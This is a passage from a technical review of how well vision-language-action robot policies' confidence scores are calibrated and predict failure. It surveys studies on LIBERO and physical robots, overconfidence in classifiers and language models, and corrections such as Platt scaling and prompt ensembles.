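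Averaging confidence over all the steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the episode but generally made ECE worse. Failed episodes received lower values than successful ones, but the values were still far too high. Near the end of OpenVLA's Spatial episodes, the group with the lowest average confidence almost never succeeded, yet its confidence remained high. A gate could still use such a score if its threshold were set using past episodes.

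Zollo and Zemel illustrate a stopping rule with a robot that has to put a wine bottle on a rack. The rule stops the robot if its confidence is in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the gripper is touching an object or within a few inches of one. In one episode, confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. The rule could have stopped it before contact. In another, confidence began below the threshold but recovered while the gripper was still far from the bottle, and the robot succeeded. The rule would have made some mistakes, such as stopping a grasp in an episode that succeeded. Zollo and Zemel had no automatic way to detect nearby objects, and they present the rule as a proof of concept.

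All these results come from simulated robots doing tasks that resemble their training data, without sensor noise, delays or hardware faults. Zollo and Zemel warn against taking the results as evidence that the policies are safe in real use, and say that low ECE in one setting does not guarantee low ECE in another.

### Ranking failures above successes

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues directly tested how well confidence ranks successful episodes above failed ones, including episodes from physical robots. They computed five scores from token probabilities without training on outcomes. Three used the probabilities of the chosen tokens: the value for the least certain token, the average over tokens, and the average over tokens and past time steps. The other two averaged entropy, one with past time steps and one without. They evaluated each score on two groups of tasks for each of five combinations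 of policy and robot, which gives 50 AUROC values.

| Policy | Robot | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Simulated, LIBERO long tasks | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| UniVLA | Simulated, LIBERO long tasks | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| π0-FAST | Simulated, LIBERO long tasks | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| OpenVLA | Physical WidowX arm | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| π0-FAST | Physical Franka arm | 0.47 | 0.53 |

(The UniVLA in this table is a different model from the one that Zollo and Zemel tested, despite the shared name.)

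Only six of the 50 values were above 0.55, and 32 were below 0.5, so failures tended to look slightly safer than successes. The least certain token in π0-FAST gave the best result, with 0.62 on one group of tasks and 0.63 on the other. Godwin's *CalVLA* also started from a baseline that did worse than chance at ranking failures.

Failed LIBERO episodes run longer than successful ones, so any score that tends to grow over time will appear to predict failure. To remove this effect, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues cut every episode to the length of the shortest one for the same task. This makes the comparison fairer but discards later warning signs, so the LIBERO results may understate how well the scores can predict failure.

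The physical robot data did not have this problem, because every WidowX episode lasted 50 steps and all Franka episodes of the same task had the same length. Each of the 13 Franka tasks also has 30 successes and 30 failures, so a score cannot do well just by being higher on harder tasks. It has to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, and none of the five scores could do so.

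Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also report Brier scores for the untrained scores, and most are worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. This is weaker evidence than the AUROC values, which depend only on ranking and not on scale, because entropies and negative log probabilities are not designed to be read as probabilities.

Confidence can rank episodes at near-chance level and still have the low calibration errors that Zollo and Zemel sometimes found. On the Object suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 88% of episodes and had an ECE of 0.060. A policy that reported the same confidence of about 0.85 in every episode would have a lower ECE, about 0.03, but would not rank any episode above another.

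The two studies also tested only some of the same tasks. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues did not test the Object suite, where OpenVLA had its lowest ECE. On the long tasks, which appeared in both studies, OpenVLA's confidence was poorly calibrated and also poor at ranking.

### When averages hide brief uncertainty

Some of these weak results may be due to how a score combines time steps. Tang and colleagues compared the average entropy of an OpenVLA episode with scores designed to preserve short periods of high uncertainty. They chose settings on half of the episodes in each suite and measured AUROC on the other half.

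| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest 70-step window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest 60-step window, weighted by reversals | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| As above, with settings tuned for each suite | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

The third score gives nine times as much weight to the entropy of a component that has just reversed direction, since shaking or hesitation often comes before a failure. The fourth uses recorded outcomes to choose the window length, the weight for reversals and a separate weight for each of the seven components, so it is not a raw score. The gripper received the highest permitted weight on every suite, which fits the fact that many manipulation failures happen during grasping or release.

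The settings tuned on Spatial alone also worked on other suites. AUROC was 0.780 on Object, 0.819 on Goal and 0.715 on the long tasks, well above the average-entropy score in each case.

On the long tasks, average entropy was no better than chance, consistent with the results of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues. The AUROC of 0.845 on Spatial shows that raw entropy can sometimes rank failures well, but OpenVLA's success rate on the ten Spatial tasks ranged from 50% to 94%. A score that was higher on difficult tasks would reach an AUROC above 0.5 even if it could not distinguish a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task. Tang and colleagues do not report AUROC within individual tasks, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from task difficulty.

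Episode length is also a concern because Tang and colleagues score whole episodes and do not report a common cutoff. Failed episodes are usually longer and contain more windows, so their highest window score will tend to be higher by chance. For example, if a harmless burst of uncertainty has a 5% chance of occurring in any given stretch, it will appear in 14% of episodes with three stretches and 30% of those with seven.

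Episode length probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. The highest single entropy value would also benefit from longer episodes, yet it did worse than the average. Sustained uncertainty seems more informative than a brief spike or an overall mean, but the size of the benefit won't be clear until someone repeats the comparison over equal lengths of time.

A robot could use a windowed score while it acts, stopping as soon as one window passes the threshold. But a 70-step window covers about 3.5 seconds, and a robot can drop a glass in much less time.

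### Disagreement that measures added noise

Repeated sampling is the main alternative to token probabilities, but its value depends on how the samples are produced. Several recent systems generate a number of candidate actions and use a separate scorer to choose one. Some create the candidates by adding random noise to a single action:

aₖ = a₀ + σ · ξₖ

Here a₀ is the policy's original action, ξₖ is random noise drawn separately for each candidate, and σ is the noise level, which an engineer chooses.

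*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether disagreement among such candidates shows that the policy is uncertain. It uses OpenVLA-OFT, the successor to OpenVLA, with five noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20, and measures disagreement as the greatest distance between any two candidates. It also tests a confidence score based on the probability that the original policy assigns to the chosen action.

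Confidence and disagreement each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the noise level. Ignoring the sign, their correlations with safety violations were only 0.05 and 0.01, respectively.

The formula explains the result for disagreement. The difference between two candidates is σ(ξᵢ − ξⱼ) because the policy's action, a₀, cancels out. Neither the action nor the camera image that led to it affects the distance between candidates. Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.20 makes them about four times as far apart in every scene, whether the object is familiar or new to the robot. A gate based on this score would therefore depend mostly on σ, which the engineer sets.

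Singh and colleagues then sampled candidates from the policy's own token probabilities, varying the temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens are sampled. Correlation with the setting fell to about 0.4 for both scores, while correlation with violations rose to 0.25 for confidence and 0.20 for disagreement. These samples reflect what the policy learned, so their spread can vary with the scene. A small network trained on recorded violations still did better, reaching 0.40. It also received camera features, the robot's state and the task's identity.

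This study measured excessive force, not task failure. Singh and colleagues set each task's limit at 50 newtons or at 10 newtons above the peak force that nearly all expert demonstrations stayed within, whichever was larger. By this standard, 8.6% of candidates were unsafe. A single limit of 50 newtons would have raised the figure to 45%, because experts exceeded it in 92% of demonstrations with a packet of butter. The correlations could differ for ordinary task failures, but adding noise to a fixed action would still produce disagreement that does not depend on the scene.

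### Disagreement between two flow-matching policies

Römer and colleagues tested their ensemble score on flow-matching policies, usually with two models. They made these by fine-tuning one pretrained model twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time. The method needs no examples of failure, but it requires a second model, so it uses more than the raw confidence of a single policy.

The first test compared average uncertainty with success rate on each of the ten long LIBERO tasks, to see whether uncertainty at the start of an episode shows which tasks are difficult. In the table, 1 means that success always falls as uncertainty rises, and 0 means no relationship. The comparison score is the entropy of actions sampled from a single policy.

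| Policy | Disagreement between two copies | Entropy of one policy's samples |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 0.55 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| X-VLA, 0.9 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| FastWAM, 6 billion parameters | 0.44 | −0.29 |

Disagreement between the copies predicted success better than the single-policy score did for all three policies. For FastWAM, which also learns to predict future video, the single-policy score correlated with success in the wrong direction.

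The experiment favoured the method in one respect. Römer and colleagues included demonstrations of three of the ten tasks in the initial training data so that the policies would begin with different levels of skill. This created large gaps in experience, which disagreement between models should be good at detecting. The test also ranks tasks, whereas a gate usually has to decide about a particular attempt. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that some scenes may look simple at the start but become difficult once the robot makes contact.

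In a second test, Römer and colleagues used the score to detect failures while the robot was working. They set the alarm threshold using only successful episodes, then changed the conditions. In simulation, they altered features such as camera position, lighting and object layout. In trials with a physical Franka arm, they placed unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background while the robot stacked bowls or put a Lego brick in a drawer.

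The reported metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that do not. Guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.79 in the altered LIBERO tasks, 0.73 on the physical robot and 0.64 in Push-T, a simple simulation in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The average across the three was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative and 0.61 for the entropy of one policy's samples.

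Most of the advantage came from fewer false alarms. The score raised no alarm in 81% of successful episodes, compared with 58% and 54% for two methods that look for unfamiliar camera images. An unfamiliar object in the background changes the image without necessarily making the task harder. Combined with the 81% figure, the score's balanced accuracy of 0.72 implies that it missed about 37% of failures.

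On the physical robot, the standard version added 89 milliseconds to each prediction, which then took about 1.5 times as long. A faster version replaced the second trained model with a copy that had small random changes to its weights. It added 29 milliseconds, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Using four trained copies raised balanced accuracy to 0.78, but predictions took about 2.5 times as long.

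### Detecting failures from one denoising path

Rao and colleagues do without the second model by measuring how much the path from noise to action bends. They tested this measure on four flow-matching policies: π0.5, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA. Each policy attempted tasks from LIBERO and from RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

Since harmless movements can also produce a high value for a moment, the alarm responds to a running total:

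Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − μ − k)

Here zₜ is the latest score, μ is the usual level in successful episodes, and k is a small allowance for normal variation. The total grows when scores stay high and falls towards zero when they return to normal. Rao and colleagues set the alarm threshold from 50 successful episodes, aiming for false alarms in 10% of successes.

The score detected between 40% and 87% of failures, averaging 66% across the eight combinations of policy and benchmark. The detector from *SAFE*, which learns from both successful and failed episodes, averaged 68%. Two methods based on repeated sampling averaged 55% and 60%, although they drew 32 samples for every decision. One of them, which compares overlapping predictions, detected only 6% of π0.5's failures on RoboCasa, where the robot executed each chunk in full before predicting the next, so there was no overlap.

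The effect of these rates on a gate would depend heavily on how often the policy fails. The following figures assume that exactly 10% of successful episodes trigger a false alarm and that the robot stops at every alarm.

| Policy and benchmark | Failure rate without a gate | Failures detected | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 3.7% | 85% | 87% | 0.6% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 19.4% | 87% | 75% | 3.4% |
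| π0.5, RoboCasa | 22.9% | 49% | 81% | 14.4% |
| VLA-JEPA, RoboCasa | 31.9% | 40% | 80% | 23.8% |

On LIBERO, the gate would remove most failures, but about three quarters of π0.5's alarms would interrupt episodes that would have succeeded. On RoboCasa, about one in seven of the π0.5 episodes that the gate let finish would still fail.

Some of the detection may be due to episode length. On average, 53% of π0.5's failed LIBERO episodes lasted longer than the longest of the 50 successful episodes used to set the threshold, so a simple timer could have caught them with very few false alarms. But it would have caught them later than the bending score, which typically raised its alarm 19 chunks of action before the end. The threshold episodes lasted up to about 38 chunks, and the longest tasks have a limit of 52, so the timer would go off about 14 chunks before the limit. Rao and colleagues used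 the same running total for every method, so episode length affects the detection rates more than it affects the comparison between methods.

An alarm can sound well before the end of an episode and still come after the damage. In one example, the score stayed low while a robot picked up a pitcher without difficulty. The pitcher then slipped from the gripper, the score rose, and the alarm sounded several chunks later. An alarm at that point could still be used to stop the robot or call a person.

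The score also missed failures in which the policy consistently chose the wrong action. In one episode, a robot told to turn off a burner turned on a different one, and the path from noise to action stayed nearly straight throughout. Other missed failures involved fine movements, such as pressing a small microwave button, where an error too small to affect the score was enough to make the task fail. Some of the false alarms were less clearly mistakes, because the robot had fumbled an object and tried again before succeeding, and the simulator recorded a success.

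## Sources of overconfidence in generative models

Whether a network's confidence is too high, too low or about right depends largely on its training. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and language models, whose answers are easy to mark as right or wrong. Robot policies use many of the same architectures and training methods, but only some of the findings apply to them.

### Early work on image classifiers

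Much of the concern about overconfidence dates from 2017, when Guo, Pleiss and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared a small five-layer image classifier with a newer 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

One explanation for overconfidence starts with the training loss. Classifiers usually learn by minimising −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. With two options, if the correct one's logit is higher by d, then p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Widening the gap from 2 to 4 raises p from 0.88 to 0.98 and cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018, even though the network's answer was already correct. A large network can keep widening the gap for nearly every training image. It then makes similarly confident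 predictions on new images, where some of its answers are wrong.

In one training run, longer training reduced the large network's test error from 29% to 27% but worsened its calibration. Guo and colleagues also linked overconfidence to wider and deeper networks and to weaker regularisation (penalties that discourage extreme weights), though they did not claim to have proved that these were causes.

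Four years later the trend seemed to have stopped. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found that some of the newest were highly accurate and well calibrated. Increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration, and architecture appeared to matter more.

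More recent classifiers are often underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, with an accuracy of 86.2%, was underconfident and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Overconfidence is therefore a common result of training rather than a fixed property of neural networks, so a new model's calibration has to be measured.

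### Confidence on unfamiliar images

Good calibration on familiar data may not last when conditions change. In 2019, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by distorting images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data, worked well on ordinary images but poorly on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles of separately trained networks did better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Many of the methods were also confident on data unrelated to the task, for example when a classifier of handwritten digits received pictures of letters.

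Later work supports the finding about ensembles. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Ensembling remained one of the most effective ways to improve calibration. Classifiers that started from a large pretrained model were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, which is mildly encouraging for VLAs. But methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often made it worse under the original ones.

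Hekler and colleagues found that changed conditions generally raise a model's confidence relative to its accuracy. This worsens calibration if the model was already overconfident, but may improve it if the model was underconfident. On a newly collected version of a standard image test, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for newer ones.

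Correcting a model's calibration on ordinary images can make its calibration worse on distorted ones. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence on ordinary images that had offset the shift toward overconfidence under distortion. For EVA, one of the newer models, scaling increased ECE by 0.034 at the strongest level of distortion. A low calibration error under new conditions can result from two errors cancelling, and may disappear if the conditions change again.

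### Language models before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when all the options were listed with letter labels before the model answered. After RLHF the models appeared miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed this. The correction would reduce a logit gap of 4 to 1.6, and a confidence of 0.98 to 0.83. It doesn't change the order of the options, so much of the information in the probabilities had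 survived RLHF, but their scale was wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) described a similar pattern, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training. GPT-4 could still be well calibrated on some tests. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), the medical exam answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time.

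Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, which is close to what a robot needs to decide whether to act. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question and partly generalized to new kinds, but were poorly calibrated there.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the good calibration of base models. The researchers sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

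Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss by adjusting its confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of two-option questions but correct on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Training on next-token prediction should produce such adjustments if they are simple enough to learn. To learn them, the model must have some internal estimate of which answer it will give before it starts writing, which is harder to form when a long chain of reasoning precedes the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this argument and support the rest with weaker theorems and experiments.

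The same account may explain why *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found ECE above 0.3 in every base model it tested on mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, made the models even more overconfident. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning tended to produce more accurate but overconfident models. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, gave better calibration but smaller gains in accuracy.

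Supervised training can also improve calibration while making the confidence score less useful for a gate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added a supervised stage to improve calibration. This stage reduced ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 on unfamiliar problems, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61.

### How reinforcement learning narrows a distribution

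Reinforcement learning increases the probability of whatever earns more reward. Consider a policy that can grasp a cup in two ways, which succeed 90% and 88% of the time. If p is the probability of choosing the better grip, the expected success rate is

0.90p + 0.88(1 − p) = 0.88 + 0.02p

Expected success is highest when the policy chooses the grip with probability p = 1, so training only to maximise success makes the policy completely confident in a grip that fails one time in ten.

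Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original policy chose each grip half the time, the best policy under the usual form of this penalty has

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂) / β))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two success rates and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.02, confidence in the better grip is 0.73, and with β = 0.005 it is 0.98. Because the formula contains only the difference between the success rates, grips that succeed 12% and 10% of the time would give the same confidence as grips that succeed 90% and 88% of the time. In this simplified one-step case, confidence after reinforcement learning reflects which action is better and how the developer set β, so it can't be used to judge whether the robot should act.

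Experiments often show language models' output distributions narrowing during training. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of an agent that searches for information fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) calls such collapse common under GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (2025) notes that entropy tends to end up very low in models trained on reasoning tasks.

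Earlier supervised training can strengthen the effect. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared a model trained for one pass over its supervised data with one trained for 5.8 passes. The second model had lower entropy, and reinforcement learning increased the ratio between the two models' entropies from 4.3 to 12.3. Once a model's attempts are nearly identical, they all earn the same reward, which gives the algorithm no signal to learn from.

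However, entropy does not always collapse. In *SSL4RL* (2025), the entropy of vision-language models fell at first and then rose again, which the paper attributes to the penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Confidence as a basis for abstaining

A confidence gate can still work with an overconfident model if wrong answers receive lower scores than correct ones. Three recent studies tested this on language and vision-language models.

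Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos to Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Without a confidence threshold, the model answered 98.7% of the questions and was wrong on 23.6% of those. A threshold of 0.71 worked well on these questions, reducing the error rate to 9.4% and the share of questions answered to 63.7%.

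Ortiz then reduced the number of frames from about 18 to six. Median confidence stayed at 0.9, and the average fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. At the same threshold, the error rate was still about 9%, while coverage fell to 53.7%. Ortiz concludes from this that confidence does not depend on how much evidence the model has.

The number of frames is a questionable measure, because many questions can be answered from a few frames. Without a threshold, the error rate rose by only 3.8 percentage points, which is close to the fall in average confidence. In the paper's main example, the model lost frames and gave a wrong answer with 0.70 confidence, which the 0.71 threshold would have blocked.

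A second experiment supports Ortiz's conclusion better. It used token probabilities instead of stated confidence, and in two conditions the model saw only half of the video.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 18, whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% | 4.7 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% | 6.3 |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 86.1% | 8.8 |
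| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 87.2% | 8.5 |

Accuracy fell when half of the events were missing, but confidence barely changed. The differences are modest for a test of 300 questions. A robot with a blocked camera could have a similar problem if its policy fills in the missing part of the scene from patterns in its training data.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, examined whether models act on the confidence they state. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer cost λ points. A model with confidence c should answer only if c − (1 − c)λ is at least 0, which means

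c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points the threshold is 0.91, and with 100 points it is 0.99. The prompt included the penalty, but the models still answered almost every question. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence did not change as the penalty rose, which is reasonable because a penalty does not affect whether an answer is correct.

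The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores adjust for the size of the penalty. In the last column, an external program applied the formula to the model's stated confidence and made the decision for the model.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the formula | Score, model decides | Score, program decides |
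|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The external rule helped every model, which is a good reason to keep a gate's threshold outside the model. But even with the rule, every model scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. The formula assumes calibrated confidence, and these models were far too confident on these hard questions. Newer models may behave differently.

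Whether a confidence threshold works can depend on the model. *Cheap When Confident*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B on geometry questions with diagrams. Both were correct on just under 70% of the questions. Claude's average confidence on its wrong answers was 0.70, and keeping only its most confident 40% of answers raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.86. Pixtral's average confidence on its wrong answers was 0.94. Because 63% of its answers had the same top confidence value, no threshold could separate them, and its accuracy never rose above 0.75. Four rounds of feedback in the prompt did not measurably improve calibration. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only 40 questions.

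### What carries over to robot policies

A token-based VLA learns from demonstrations in much the same way as a base language model learns from text. *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026) describes the standard method, which maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. Averaged over N recorded steps, the loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, l)

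Here π(aₜ | oₜ, l) is the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action aₜ, given the observation oₜ and the instruction l. The formula has no term for whether the task succeeded. If developers keep only successful demonstrations, a network trained on them to predict the outcome would learn to predict success every time.

The argument of Nakkiran and colleagues therefore suggests only that imitation could produce calibrated predictions of what a demonstrator would do in scenes like those in the training data, but it gives no reason to expect calibrated predictions of whether the robot will succeed.

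Fine-tuning may weaken even the first kind of calibration. Developers usually make several training passes over LIBERO's few demonstrations, which resembles the conditions in which Guo and colleagues saw confidence rise after the network had learned its training examples. But *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested vision-language models before and after fine-tuning on questions about images, and calibration improved more often than it worsened.

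Zollo and Zemel's results show that VLAs can also be underconfident. On the Spatial suite, UniVLA failed in only 2.8% of episodes but had an ECE of 0.162. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence can explain at most 0.028 of that error, and the rest must come from underconfidence. OpenVLA's larger ECE on the long tasks, where it failed almost half the time, is much more likely to reflect overconfidence.

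Reinforcement learning is increasingly common as a later stage of VLA training, but no published work appears to measure a VLA's action entropy or calibration before and after it. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) is related but uses uncertainty to control exploration during training. The results from language models make it plausible that reinforcement learning narrows a VLA's action distribution. If so, token probabilities would move towards 1 and repeated samples from a flow-matching policy would become more alike, whether or not the chosen action works. A developer could easily check this by recording entropy, ECE and AUROC on the same tasks before and after training. Godwin argues that confidence and control performance need to be evaluated together, which would also reveal a policy that succeeds more often but has become harder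 to gate.

### Measuring gaps in the demonstrations

If imitation gives a policy no reliable way to express that a scene is unfamiliar, another option is to compare the scene directly with the training data. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, from October 2026, does this for SmolVLA. It takes the network's internal representation of a new observation and measures how far it is from the representations of demonstrated observations. With a single stored demonstration at distance d, the score would be

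u = 1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²) / (1 + λ)

Here ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades and λ is a small constant, such as 0.001. The score is about 0.001 for an observation identical to the demonstration, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and almost 1 far away. The full method combines all stored demonstrations and allows for overlap between them. It doesn't need a second policy or records of success and failure.

The researchers followed the experiment of Römer and colleagues, in which the policy was initially trained on demonstrations of only three of the ten long LIBERO tasks. They tested one version of the score on the vision-language part of the network and another on the part that generates actions. In the table, the correlations are averaged over two stages, before and after training on further demonstrations, and AUROC comes from the later stage.

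| Score | Correlation with success across tasks | AUROC for failures within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in vision-language features | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Distance in action features | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Entropy of one policy's sampled actions | 0.43 | Near or below 0.5 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.5 by construction |

The number of demonstrations of each task predicted its success rate at least as well as any uncertainty score did. This test therefore mostly measures a score's ability to identify which tasks the policy was trained on. That ability is useful when a robot is given a new task, for which no count is available.

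Entropy's moderate correlation may have the same cause. Before the policy received the extra demonstrations, its sampled actions varied more on tasks it had never seen, and entropy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with missing demonstrations. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21.

Within a task, chance limited how well any score could predict outcomes. The researchers ran the policy three times from each starting arrangement, and in the later stage, about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between runs that began identically. No score computed only from the starting scene can predict that part, which may help explain why confidence at the first time step was so uninformative in the study by Zollo and Zemel.

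The scores worked better in tests where the researchers used policies trained on all ten tasks and deliberately changed the starting conditions. Across 17 kinds of change, AUROC for telling altered scenes from normal ones averaged 0.86 for the action features, 0.81 for the vision-language features and 0.80 for disagreement between two policies. All three also detected instructions that named objects missing from the scene. A 3 cm error in the robot's reported position was harder to detect, and the vision-language features did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.

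In a related test with 12 altered conditions, AUROC for predicting failure within a task rose to 0.79, 0.76 and 0.75 respectively. The researchers also used the scores to choose which attempts to pass to a stronger policy. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the best choice in hindsight, the action features reached 0.46 and the other two scores each reached 0.40. The stronger policy had been trained on the same kinds of change, so it was unusually well suited to take over.

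Speed is the method's clearest advantage. Scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with the vision-language features and 38.8 minutes with two policies. The experiments covered one policy architecture in simulation, with three training runs.

However, an unfamiliar scene is not necessarily dangerous. The action features detected some changes almost perfectly, but the effects of those changes ranged from a drop of less than 20 percentage points in the success rate to complete failure. A gate that stopped the robot whenever the score was high would prevent many failures but also block attempts the robot could have completed.

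## Ways to correct a policy's confidence

The simplest corrections map a policy's existing confidence score to a new value. Others train a separate estimator on recorded episodes, or retrain the policy so that its probabilities more closely match how often it succeeds.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling passes a confidence score c through an S-shaped curve:

g(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αc + β)))

The developer runs the policy for a number of episodes, records the confidence and outcome of each, and chooses the α and β that make the recorded outcomes most probable. α sets how steeply the corrected score rises with the original one, and β shifts the curve up or down. The correction does not change the robot's actions.

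If α is positive, g(c) increases with c, so Platt scaling changes neither the order of the episodes nor the AUROC. For any threshold on the corrected score, some threshold on the original score lets through the same episodes. Platt scaling therefore helps an engineer set a threshold in meaningful units, but it cannot help the gate separate successes from failures.

OpenVLA's first-step confidence on the long LIBERO tasks carries almost no information about the outcome. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.2% of these episodes, and its confidence had an ECE of 0.381 and a Brier score of 0.398. If confidence is unrelated to the outcome, the best fit has α close to 0 and β close to log(0.532 / 0.468), or 0.13, so every episode receives a corrected confidence of about 0.53. This correction lowers ECE almost to zero and the Brier score to 0.249, but the gate can then only allow every episode or block every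 episode.

A negative α would reverse the order, which could turn an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60. This is useful only if low confidence still correlates with success in new episodes, and there is usually little reason to expect that.

### Rephrased instructions and separate scaling

Zollo and Zemel proposed two corrections designed for VLAs. One is a prompt ensemble, which averages the policy's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug". The wording should not affect whether the robot succeeds, so they treated differences in confidence between wordings as noise that averaging can reduce. A language model wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction, but the robot carried out only the action chosen for the original wording. The method needed no record of past outcomes.

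They tested OpenVLA on three suites and the other three models on the Spatial suite. ECE fell in five of the six cases, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA, and rose slightly for MolmoAct. The Brier score also improved in five cases, but by less. This suggests averaging mostly brought confidence closer to the overall success rate, and did less to help identify which episodes would succeed.

Results in *VLAConf* support this interpretation. The study applied prompt ensembles followed by Platt scaling to a token-based version of OpenVLA-OFT. On the Spatial suite, ECE before the robot moved was only 0.018. The Brier score was 0.1820, almost the same as the 0.1824 from always forecasting the suite's success rate of 76.0%. The corrected score was therefore well calibrated but barely helped predict which episodes would succeed. It was also slow, taking an average of 713 milliseconds per estimate across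 three suites, compared with 65 for the original instruction alone.

The other correction fits a separate Platt curve to each of the seven action components and averages the results:

c′ = (1/7) · Σ_d 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_d · c_d + β_d)))

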